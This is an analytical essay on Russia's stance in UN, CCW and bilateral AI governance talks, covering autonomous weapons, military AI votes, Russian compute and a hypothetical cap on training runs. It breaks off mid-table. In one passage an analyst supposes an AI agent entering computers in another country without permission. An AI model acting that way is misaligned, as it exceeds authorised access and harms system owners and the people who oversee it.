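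The text has thirteen points and confirms the UN's central role in discussing AI, according to 72news.ru. It excludes military uses and calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life, Kommersant reports. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) says the resolution opposes a monopoly on AI by a small group of countries and corporations and calls for wider access for developing nations.

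Dmitry Chumakov, another of Nebenzya's deputies, called the text simple and free of politics. He said Western countries had used pretexts to delay important decisions and had objected most to the parts on sharing technology and helping other countries develop. His account is plausible, though incomplete, since the United States restricts exports of chips and models, and most readers would read the line on monopolies as criticism of American companies.

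But this cannot be the whole explanation. Western governments had accepted two resolutions in 2024 that also asked for help for developing countries, and several of them had worked to create the bodies that Russia now wanted to support. Since the invasion of Ukraine they have been reluctant to give Russia a diplomatic success, and having North Korea and Belarus as sponsors made the resolution harder for them to support. Some may also have thought the resolution unnecessary, as the Panel and the Dialogue were already working.

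Chumakov also said that most delegations did not believe the opponents' arguments, but only 79 of the 178 countries that voted, or 44%, were in favour. The rest opposed the resolution or abstained. There were 42 abstentions, evidently because many governments that would like more access to AI did not want to choose between Russia and the West to get it.

A Russian proposal can still succeed after a narrow vote. In December 2019 the General Assembly approved Russia's plan to negotiate a convention on cybercrime by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions, a very similar result. Western governments had opposed the plan but joined the negotiations and secured human rights safeguards. The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote five years later, and Russia, China, Britain and the European Union all signed it in October 2025. The AI resolution, however, does not start treaty negotiations.

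### How far words and votes agree

Pushing a resolution through against 57 votes is hard to reconcile with Repkin's statement, two months earlier, that talks on AI must rest on consensus. Chumakov explained the move by saying that the other side was stalling. A Russian diplomat could add that the General Assembly often votes on resolutions, and that Russia asks for consensus only in the bodies that work out the rules. Russia's behaviour since 2018 fits this distinction. But it also means that Russia accepts a majority when it has one and insists on consensus when it might lose. This is common among governments, but it weakens the claim that consensus is a matter of principle.

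Russia has mostly acted in line with its statements on the choice of forum. It accepted the creation of the Panel and the Dialogue, voted for the Panel's members when the United States did not, sent a deputy minister to Geneva and then proposed a resolution to support both bodies. Even its objection to the Security Council is consistent with a preference for bodies that every state can join.

The votes are much weaker evidence of whether Russia would accept common rules, because none of these decisions would have required it to change anything at home. A government that wanted the UN to regulate AI could have voted this way, and so could one that wanted endless discussion there. Russia's amendment to the Pact suggests that it wanted endless discussion, as does Repkin's insistence that each state decide what human control means. The cybercrime convention suggests that Russia did want regulation,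 since it worked for years to get a binding treaty and signed it even though the text differed considerably from its first draft.

Russia's position may soon become clearer. Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General has urged governments to create a global framework for AI safety within a year. If they take up the idea, Russia will have to decide whether the UN may set any minimum requirement for models such as GigaChat, or whether it supports a UN role only in discussion and aid.

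## Whether military AI needs new rules

Russia has so far been able to support UN talks on civilian AI without accepting any new obligation. For military AI, the question of new obligations came up directly in November 2026, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the conference ended without adopting the word.

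Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will hit. A drone that a pilot steers by video is not autonomous. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, such as the guns that warships have long used to shoot down incoming missiles.

Both sides agree that international humanitarian law, the law of war, applies to these weapons. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions before an attack. Most states think these general duties do not settle how far a commander may rely on a machine, so they want specific prohibitions and limits. Russia considers the existing law sufficient if states apply it in good faith. It also wants the talks to stay in the CCW, where no decision can pass without its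 consent.

### How the Geneva talks work

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide everything by consensus. They have passed no new law regulating weapons in thirty years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. They did adopt a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, but it set no limits on new kinds of weapon.

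The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the most useful precedent, because states banned those weapons before armies used them in battle. Russia later accepted the ban.

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the convention in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts has dealt with the subject since 2017. The group is open to every party, and despite its name, most of its members are diplomats. The Dutch government briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* explains that the group received its first three-year mandate in 2023, with a final report due at the 2026 review conference. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* describes the group's task as formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature, which leaves open whether it would be a treaty.

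The group's Dutch chair kept a "rolling text", a draft he revised as delegations commented on each part. WILPF, an international women's peace organisation, counted over 40 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the text at the start of the March 2026 session and over 70 by the end, after a group of African states had joined. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, as their chair later told a preparatory meeting (UN Transcripts).

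They had to weaken the text to get there. Before the March session, some participants had already complained that agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the September report heavily watered down and blames both countries. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for new law, so he is not neutral. But the report also contains a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which states had disputed for years, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*.

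### Russia's paper of June 2026

Between those two sessions, UN members met in Geneva for three days to discuss military AI more broadly. This was the first such meeting under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Russia had voted against the resolution that convened the meeting but still submitted a nine-page working paper. Most of the paper responds, paragraph by paragraph, to the Secretary-General's 2025 report 80/78, which *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin) describes as his first on AI in the military domain.

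#### What Russia accepts and rejects

Russia does not object to a multilateral dialogue on military AI if governments conduct it, every state can take part and decisions are made by consensus. It would let non-governmental groups advise but not "politicise" the talks. Russia wants the expert group in Geneva to be the main forum, under a new mandate after 2026. It would leave the remaining questions to the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes all UN members and can only make recommendations.

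Russia is willing to discuss topics including definitions, voluntary transparency, access to technology for developing countries, and AI systems that directly support combat operations. The last topic could be the most useful because it covers programs that suggest targets to a commander, which a definition of autonomous weapons leaves out as long as a person gives the order.

Russia rejects two other UN venues. It fears that adding a topic to the Conference on Disarmament would worsen the long deadlock there, and argues that a new open-ended working group would cost money during a UN cash shortage. The shortage is real, but eight months earlier, in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Vorontsov (2025) had praised the UN's open-ended working group on information security as one of the most efficient in UN history and taken pride in Russia's part in founding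 it. So cost is unlikely to be Russia's main objection.

Russia also opposes international oversight and "discriminatory" export controls. It considers making companies comply with the law an internal matter and opposes any international help with it. It wants to keep ethics and human rights law out of the discussion because states already disagree about how human rights law relates to the law of war.

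#### The legal argument

Russia argues that talks on prohibitions would be premature because states do not yet share a basic vocabulary, including a definition of AI. This objection was reasonable in June but became weaker in September, when Russia joined the consensus on a text defining weapons that choose their own targets. A treaty on these weapons does not need an agreed definition of AI, since some of them don't use AI.

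Russia's main claim in the paper is that existing law already contains a broad range of restrictions. But in the same passage, it says states need a "unified and clear understanding" of how that law applies to military AI before they can meet their obligations. If states need this understanding and still have to develop it, existing law is not yet enough in practice. A new protocol could supply the interpretation, but Russia would prefer recommendations and guiding principles, which a state can ignore more easily.

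For safeguards, Russia relies heavily on Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, under which a state must check whether a new weapon would break international law. The paper correctly notes that the article does not explain how to do this or require a state to publish the result. Russia considers this flexibility an advantage, but it means other governments have to trust a secret review. In 2019 Russia also withdrew its recognition of the international commission that can investigate serious violations of the same protocol, so outsiders have even less opportunity to check.

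Russia also argues that AI can make war less harmful to civilians by improving accuracy and reducing human error. This is possible, since a drone that recognises a tank might avoid the bus beside it. But it depends on the weapon being reliable, and the paper presents no test results. Russia considers it "inappropriate" to bring reliability, explainability and traceability into the talks, saying they are subjective and not legal categories. But later in the same paper, it lists greater reliability as one way of keeping a weapon under human control.

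#### What changed

Vorontsov's October 2025 speech is a good comparison because he referred to Russia's contribution to report 80/78 as a detailed account of the country's position and then went through the main points.

| Question | Speech, October 2025 | Working paper, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New restrictions | "No convincing grounds" for them | Premature until states agree on basic terms |
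| Expert group in Geneva | Best forum; should reach substantive results by the end of 2026 | Optimal forum; should continue after 2026 |
| UN Disarmament Commission | Suitable for matters that other forums do not cover | "Ideally suited" to the wider dialogue |
| Summits outside the UN | "Unacceptable" practice, with no summit named | REAIM named and called "destructive" |
| Human rights | Not a sufficient basis for new limits | Discussing them is "counterproductive" |
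| Human control | Each state decides its form | Each state decides its form, with a list of methods |

Russia's conclusions hardly changed, but it became more specific about what it would and would not discuss. Its reasons changed more over a longer period. In a 2017 paper for the expert group, it called the lack of working samples the main problem in discussing these weapons and argued against banning something so poorly understood. By October 2025 Vorontsov was describing Russia as one of the major developers of weapons that use AI. Russia can no longer call the technology hypothetical, so it now relies on arguments about vocabulary and existing law. It has called rules premature both before and after the weapons existed, so it probably does not want them at all.

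### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the provision on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It means roughly that the people using a weapon understand it well enough to predict what it will do, have a real opportunity to judge whether an attack is lawful, and remain answerable for the result.

A human presence does not guarantee control over a weapon, especially when a soldier has only seconds to approve each target. A commander may have much better control without approving individual strikes if the weapon is allowed to attack only radar stations, in a small area without civilians, for twenty minutes.

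Russia objected in earlier papers that such terms have little to do with law and politicise the talks. Others dislike the phrase too. American policy refers instead to "appropriate levels of human judgment", and delegates in Geneva have also used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In its 2026 paper, Russia accepts human control as a principle but says each state decides what form it takes, and that direct control is not the only option.

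Its list of methods is close to what supporters of a treaty want. The list includes limits on a weapon's types of target, area and duration of operation, and scale of use, as well as testing, operator training and the ability to switch the weapon off in time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has long recommended similar limits on the autonomous weapons it would still permit, and wants states to ban those that are unpredictable or that target people.

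Governments therefore disagree more about whether any part of control should be compulsory than about what control consists of. Russia's list also includes checks on the manufacture and disposal of a weapon's parts. A state free to choose its own methods could rely on those checks and call the weapon controlled even though nobody supervises it in use.

Russia is right that one formula would not suit every case, because intercepting missiles over an empty sea requires less supervision than attacking vehicles in a city. But the law of war already handles such differences. For example, states accept a common duty to take feasible precautions, even though what is feasible depends on the circumstances.

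### The review conference of November 2026

Several parties were pressing for a treaty when the conference opened on 16 November. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for negotiations limited to one year, as did Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. A clear majority supported a more cautious plan to finish a protocol by 2028. The United States proposed five years, and France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

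Russia objected on the opening day of the talks to the participation of observers such as the European Union and civil society groups, and the dispute forced delegates to talk informally (Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that the dispute led to the cancellation of several formal meetings. Russia had used similar tactics in 2024, when it insisted that each non-governmental group speak only once, informally, after states had finished their own discussion (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*).

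Observers have no vote, so they could not have forced a treaty on Russia. The objection mainly used up time in a five-day conference. It is also hard to reconcile with Russia's demand for inclusive talks, since more than sixty UN members do not belong to the CCW and some of them wanted to attend. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which also relays The Guardian's report, says that Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president on the last day because several non-members had been excluded.

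Løvold describes how the text became weaker as the end approached:

- Early in the week, most states supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".
- On Friday afternoon a new proposal called for a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
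- At about two on Saturday morning, the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. This may have been true, but it was also convenient, because the other delegations could not persuade him to agree to something he had no authority to accept.

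Accounts differ on how much blame the United States deserves. Løvold holds it jointly responsible for weakening the text. Diplomats who spoke to The Guardian thought the Russians had obstructed the talks deliberately and in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a way to agree. Both accounts could be true, because the American delegates may have wanted an agreement as long as it contained no binding rules.

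Other governments may have welcomed Russia's objections. Antena 3 names Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, although it also reports that European and NATO states were willing to consider a protocol. Because a single open opponent can block a treaty under consensus rules, governments with milder doubts never had to show whether they would have blocked it themselves.

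#### What the new mandate allows

Under the final text, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the lack of formal negotiations to Russia.

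Russia got most of what it had asked for in June: a new mandate for the same group, consensus at every step and no commitment to a treaty. But it accepted that the group must now produce an instrument and advise on whether to make it binding, though in June it had said it was premature even to start discussing prohibitions. Supporters of a treaty can use this concession, but Russia can still veto the result in 2028.

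### Votes in the General Assembly

Russia has no veto in the UN General Assembly, so votes there are a better measure of how many countries agree with it. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each resolution before the full Assembly does. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Subject | Year | First Committee | General Assembly | Russia | United States |
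|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Against | For |
| Autonomous weapons | 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Against | For |
| Autonomous weapons | 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | Against |
| AI in the military domain | 2024 | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 | Against | For |
| AI in the military domain | 2025 | 163–5–5 or 166–5–5 | 167–5–5 | Against | Against |
| AI in nuclear command | 2025 | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 | Against | Against |

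Vote totals in the committee and the full Assembly differ partly because delegations miss votes. In 2024, for example, Botswana and Grenada were among five countries that added their support in the full Assembly, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. For the 2025 committee vote on military AI, Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports 163 votes in favour, while Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports 166. In October 2026 the committee approved another resolution on autonomous weapons with 163 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

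None of these resolutions is binding. The early ones mostly called for reports and more discussion, so voting for them did not commit a country to a treaty. The 2025 text on autonomous weapons went further by calling on the CCW parties to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations". Even then, only Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. China abstained, so Russia cannot count on its closest partner's support on this subject.

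Russia explained its first vote, in 2023, mainly as a defence of the CCW. Its delegate said the resolution was aimed at undermining the expert group in Geneva, according to the United Nations record. The 2024 resolution moved part of the discussion to New York, where every UN member could take part (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). That should have been an improvement for a government that prefers inclusive talks, so Russia's opposition suggests that it cares more about consensus than inclusiveness.

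After Donald Trump returned to office, the United States changed sides and voted with Russia on the General Assembly's resolution on military AI. In 2025 its delegation said the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology and American forces. The United States therefore objects to global control in general, while Russia says its own objection is about finding the right forum.

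#### AI in nuclear command

In the 2025 nuclear resolution, the Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. They are six of the nine states with nuclear weapons.

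The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions on nuclear use, and President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in November 2024. But the resolution also covers control and communications, where armed forces may want AI to sort sensor data long before anyone considers a launch. A government could accept human control of launch decisions and still reject a demand about its most secret networks.

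Russia joined neither promise. Putin's account at Valdai of the Petrov incident suggests that he sees the danger. Russia would give up little by making a formal promise limited to launch decisions, and other nuclear states would have a common statement to start from when they discuss warning systems.

### The REAIM summits

The REAIM summits on responsible military AI are the main talks on the subject outside the UN. The Netherlands hosted the first with South Korea in February 2023 and left Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine. About sixty countries, including the United States and China, supported a general call for responsible use. A similar number endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not.

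The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its non-binding declaration on matters such as human responsibility, testing and training. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine were among the signatories, but the United States and China did not sign.

Russia complains that a small group of states is writing standards and will later ask everyone else to approve them. Ideas from REAIM do reach the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea also proposed the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI, and the UN lists an expert commission that grew out of REAIM as a contributor to report 80/78. But contributing to a report does not impose anything on Russia, and the fall from about sixty supporters to 35 suggests that REAIM is too weak to force its standards on the world.

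Russia's objection to the word "responsible" is stronger. Russia asks who decides, and by what criteria, whether a state's use of AI is responsible, and REAIM has no body to make that judgment. Russia's own proposal has the same weakness, because each state would judge for itself whether it keeps sufficient human control.

### Drones in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both use AI in drones, mostly for the last part of an attack. A pilot steers the drone towards a vehicle and marks it on the screen. If jamming then cuts the radio link, image-recognition software keeps the drone on course for the final few hundred metres. A person has still chosen the target, so under most definitions such a drone is not an autonomous weapon.

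In 2023 the Ukrainian maker of the Saker Scout told New Scientist that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without human oversight. When Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025, its security service said that AI took over from the pilots if a drone lost its signal. Videos of attacks by Russia's Lancet drone appear to show software locking on to targets. Ukrainian military intelligence said in an analysis published in June 2025 that another Russian drone, the V2U, could find and choose targets by itself using a small computer with an Nvidia processor.

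Independent investigators can confirm only part of this. They can identify a drone's cameras and processor from its wreckage and establish that it could have run image-recognition software. They cannot tell from the parts whether the software was working during a particular attack, or whether someone had approved the target. That would require the flight log or the operator's video, which armies rarely release. The evidence about the V2U comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and the claim about the Saker Scout comes from the company that sells it.

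Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) states as fact that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine. This is plausible, since jamming gives both sides a strong reason to use weapons that don't need a pilot. Anews notes more cautiously that public information does not always show how much people were involved in individual attacks.

Investigators have documented harm from drones under direct human control much more thoroughly. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by using drones to kill civilians in and around Kherson. The operators watched their victims on live video. Russia denies attacking civilians. The findings suggest that keeping a person in control is not enough, and they weaken Russia's claim that good-faith compliance with existing law will solve the problem.

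### How the arguments hold up

The best argument against Russia's position is its own policy on other technologies. In the same speech in which he saw no convincing grounds for new limits on AI weapons, Vorontsov made clear that Russia still wants binding agreements on information security. Russia and China have also campaigned since 2008 for a treaty to keep weapons out of outer space, which would limit weapons before countries deploy them. Russia therefore accepts that general law can be insufficient and that a ban can come before deployment. It has not given a good reason for treating autonomous weapons differently.

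One objection to a treaty is that compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a permitted drone may differ from a prohibited one only by a software update that an army can install in minutes. A state that obeyed the treaty could lose drones to jamming while its enemy secretly used drones that select targets without an operator. Governments also abandon humanitarian treaties when they feel threatened, as several European countries on or near Russia's border have done with the ban on anti-personnel mines.

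The difficulty of verifying compliance is a reason to write the treaty carefully, but it does not justify having none. Nobody can verify in advance that armies will follow many of the existing laws of war, including the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, yet courts still apply those laws afterwards. Blanket limits on autonomy would be hard to enforce between enemies. Armies would give up less under a ban on weapons whose effects their users cannot predict, because such weapons also endanger their own soldiers.

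A rule requiring armies to keep records would do the most to help investigators establish what happened in a disputed attack. Armies would have to store the flight log and the name of the person who chose the target. Russia could accept such a rule without giving up any type of weapon. But diplomats call this kind of record-keeping traceability, and Russia wants to keep traceability out of the talks.

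## Whether a global agreement needs Russia

In Geneva, Russia could weaken the text on autonomous weapons because nothing passes there without its consent. An agreement on frontier AI would not have to follow that rule. A few governments could negotiate it, and they would then have to decide whether they needed Russia.

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued that the United States and China should start without Russia and bring in other countries later, because only the United States and China had the talent, research institutions and computing power to train the most advanced models. People who disagree argue that Russia could undermine an agreement it had not joined. It has nuclear weapons, experienced military hackers, a Security Council veto and its own AI models. It could keep using AI in ways that the members had given up, and the members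 might then resume those uses.

### What Russia has to work with

Russia's most powerful publicly listed computer is Yandex's Chervonenkis. It entered the Top500 ranking of supercomputers in November 2021 with 1,592 Nvidia A100 processors, which would need roughly one to two megawatts of electricity. Putin told reporters in May 2026 that Google was planning several sites of a gigawatt each, according to TASS's *Russia is one of three countries developing sovereign AI, Putin says*. One such site would use at least 500 times as much power as Chervonenkis's processors. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI attributed about 75% of the computing power in its list of AI supercomputers to the United States and 15% to China. Russia probably has more computing power than these lists show, since companies do not have to report their machines.

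Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, and American export controls cover its best chips. ČT24 thinks the quality of Russian models suggests that Moscow lacks these chips, though the broadcaster cannot rule out other supply routes. Bloomberg found at least one in trade records, reporting in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia within five months. At eight processors per server, that is nearly 9,000 processors, more than five times as many as in Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer. Sanctions have evidently made chips scarce and expensive in Russia, but it can still obtain them.

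The quality of Russian models is harder to judge. Maxim Oreshkin of the presidential administration told African journalists that they might be 6 to 12 months behind, according to Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*, but he gave no test results. Russian developers often publish scores on MERA, a Russian-language benchmark from the AI Alliance, whose members include Sberbank and Yandex, so the scores are not independent. According to ČT24, Russian models lag most in general knowledge, very long texts and difficult programming. Mediafax's *Peskov* reports that Ghent University compared 14 leading models and found the most political censorship in the Russian ones, but a capable model can also refuse to discuss many subjects, so this finding does not measure capability.

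Part of the quality also comes from Chinese models. Yandex said in 2025 that it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the published weights of the Chinese model Qwen. Oreshkin's figure of 6 to 12 months may therefore partly reflect how quickly Russian firms adapt the latest Chinese release. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, the gap would probably grow.

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI researchers who have left Russia since 2022. In December 2022 Maksut Shadayev, the digital minister, said that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the IT workforce, had gone abroad and not returned, although most still worked for Russian companies. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business and kept a foreign one, Nebius, with more than a thousand staff. Nebius now builds AI data centres for customers such as Microsoft. Russia thus lost some of the people it most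 needs to build its own AI data centres.

Energy is Russia's real strength. In Shenzhen in November, Putin claimed "global advantages" in AI and linked them to nuclear power, hydropower and hydrocarbons, according to TASS's *Russia has global advantages in AI development sphere*. His investment envoy, Kirill Dmitriev, wrote that Russia's cheap energy had "solved" the bottleneck. That is not true, because Russia lacks the chips to use the electricity.

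### One of three countries?

Putin said in Astana on 29 May 2026 that Russia was one of perhaps three countries that "have a chance and are developing" sovereign AI. He said a country needed its own formula and databases for this, and cited Sberbank as a company that builds from the ground up. In October he told African leaders that only the United States, China and Russia had a full set of sovereign technological capabilities, according to the state broadcaster RT.

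More than three countries meet the standard he set in Astana. France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and a state institute in the United Arab Emirates have trained large language models from scratch. Excluding these countries because they depend on foreign chips would exclude Russia too. Russia's own economy ministry counts only the United States and China as leaders.

Rosneft, the state oil company, has also contradicted the president's account. ČT24 reports that Rosneft said it was technically unworkable to require that only Russian companies develop and train neural networks, because the country lacked the computing infrastructure and enough data in Russian. The October version of the claim is easier to defend, since few countries build their own reactors, rockets and missiles, but it has little bearing on AI. Russia is one of perhaps a dozen countries that can train a large model on imported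 hardware.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two acknowledged leaders in AI, have meanwhile begun to talk without Russia. Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at their summit in May 2026, and their governments then planned the present Trump administration's first AI talks with China for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). After Xi visited Washington that month, the two sides announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a separate channel for AI incidents, with the next round of talks due in November. InfoCom notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

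In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the US and Chinese governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it. He thought one likely trigger was an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

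Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on relations with China, said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

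Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. In the same interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also described the agreement more narrowly, as a ban on launching a "major military operation" without a human. A single drone strike would fall under the first version but probably not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally, asking for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

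If Bessent's account is right, the two countries have extended Biden and Xi's 2024 promise on nuclear weapons to other large uses of force. Chris McGuire, a former American official, had warned after the September summit that its modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He still thought talking could help both governments understand the risks.

#### Moscow's response

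Russian officials criticized Washington. In October Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov told Sputnik that the American drive to win the AI race was concentrating technology in a few states and corporations, and that "illegitimate" sanctions were becoming normal. He also objected to the American term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry was more accommodating and said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

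Sputnik quotes no criticism of China in the interview, although China had just agreed to the kind of closed talks that Alimov had rejected in Geneva in July. Beijing sees no contradiction between the talks and its support for the UN. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and repeated that the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The arrangement is less comfortable for Russia, because China, its main partner, can now settle matters with Washington before they reach a body where Russia has a vote.

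### Whether AI has entered Russia's talks with the United States

After the three-way meeting with Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, Putin told reporters that they had talked about AI and that "in general everyone agreed" on the need to pay attention to some of its uses, to prevent threats to security. ПРАЙМ reported in its headline that the three leaders had agreed on the safe use of AI, which is more than he claimed.

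Other accounts give his statement limited support. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but News' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026) describes the joint declaration without mentioning AI. Vedomosti's summary of Putin's opening remarks does not include AI among the topics he proposed. According to Key4biz's *Trump*, the leaders set out their positions on AI mainly in speeches at the Asia-Pacific summit and in the Trump–Xi meeting. Trump told NBC that he had discussed some limits on AI with Xi and that his talks with the leaders had been largely about Ukraine (Mynet's *Dünyanın gözü Çin'deki Trump-Putin-Şi zirvesindeydi*). AI probably came up in the meeting, which lasted 70 to 90 minutes, but none of these accounts describes a commitment more specific than the general pledge of cooperation in Gulf News.

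Russia's other contacts with Washington have concerned the war and business. American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November and discussed a ceasefire and territory. Two weeks later Dmitriev said that Chinese "and even American" colleagues were interested in joint projects, including data centres. He runs Russia's sovereign investment fund, so he has an interest in saying this. American firms could not supply advanced chips for such a project unless their government relaxed its export controls.

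It is clearer that AI has been used to prepare for the talks than that it has been discussed in them. According to the Ukrainian agency UNIAN, Dmitriev says he uses it to prepare proposals, for instance by asking how a draft could better reflect Russia's position.

### A cap on training runs

Suppose the leading states agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train one model, that inspectors will visit large data centres, and that manufacturers will record who buys each advanced chip. To run this scheme, the United States and China would need Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, and ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the machines that print their finest circuits. They would also need other suppliers, such as South Korea and Japan.

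Russia stays outside. The number of chips it would need to break the cap is

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training).

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. Exceeding the cap in that time would take about 290,000 chips. With servers and cooling, they would use about 400 megawatts, which a single large Russian reactor could supply.

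Russia would struggle to get enough chips to reach the cap. The servers that came through India would complete about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, or 3% of the cap, and would need almost nine years to reach it. To reach it in 100 days, Russia would have to smuggle in more than thirty times as many servers and install them without anyone noticing the site. A cap this high could therefore work for some time without Russia's consent.

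A fixed cap on training operations would not work indefinitely, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the number needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall about thirtyfold in 40 months. Members would have to lower the cap over time, and a lower cap is easier for Russia to break. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California proposed a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which Chervonenkis, a Russian computer from 2021, could exceed in about two months.

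Russia could also gain from the agreement by hosting companies that want to escape it. Russia has cheap electricity, and inspectors could not enter without its permission. To prevent this, the members would have to forbid their companies to install chips there or sell computing time to Russian customers. The American rule of November 2026 on Chinese firms' remote access has a similar aim. Hackers are harder to stop, and because a finished model is a set of files, they could steal one instead of training their own.

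Whether the strongest models stay closed makes a larger difference than any of this:

| What Russia might do from outside | If the strongest models stay closed | If developers release them openly |
|---|---|---|
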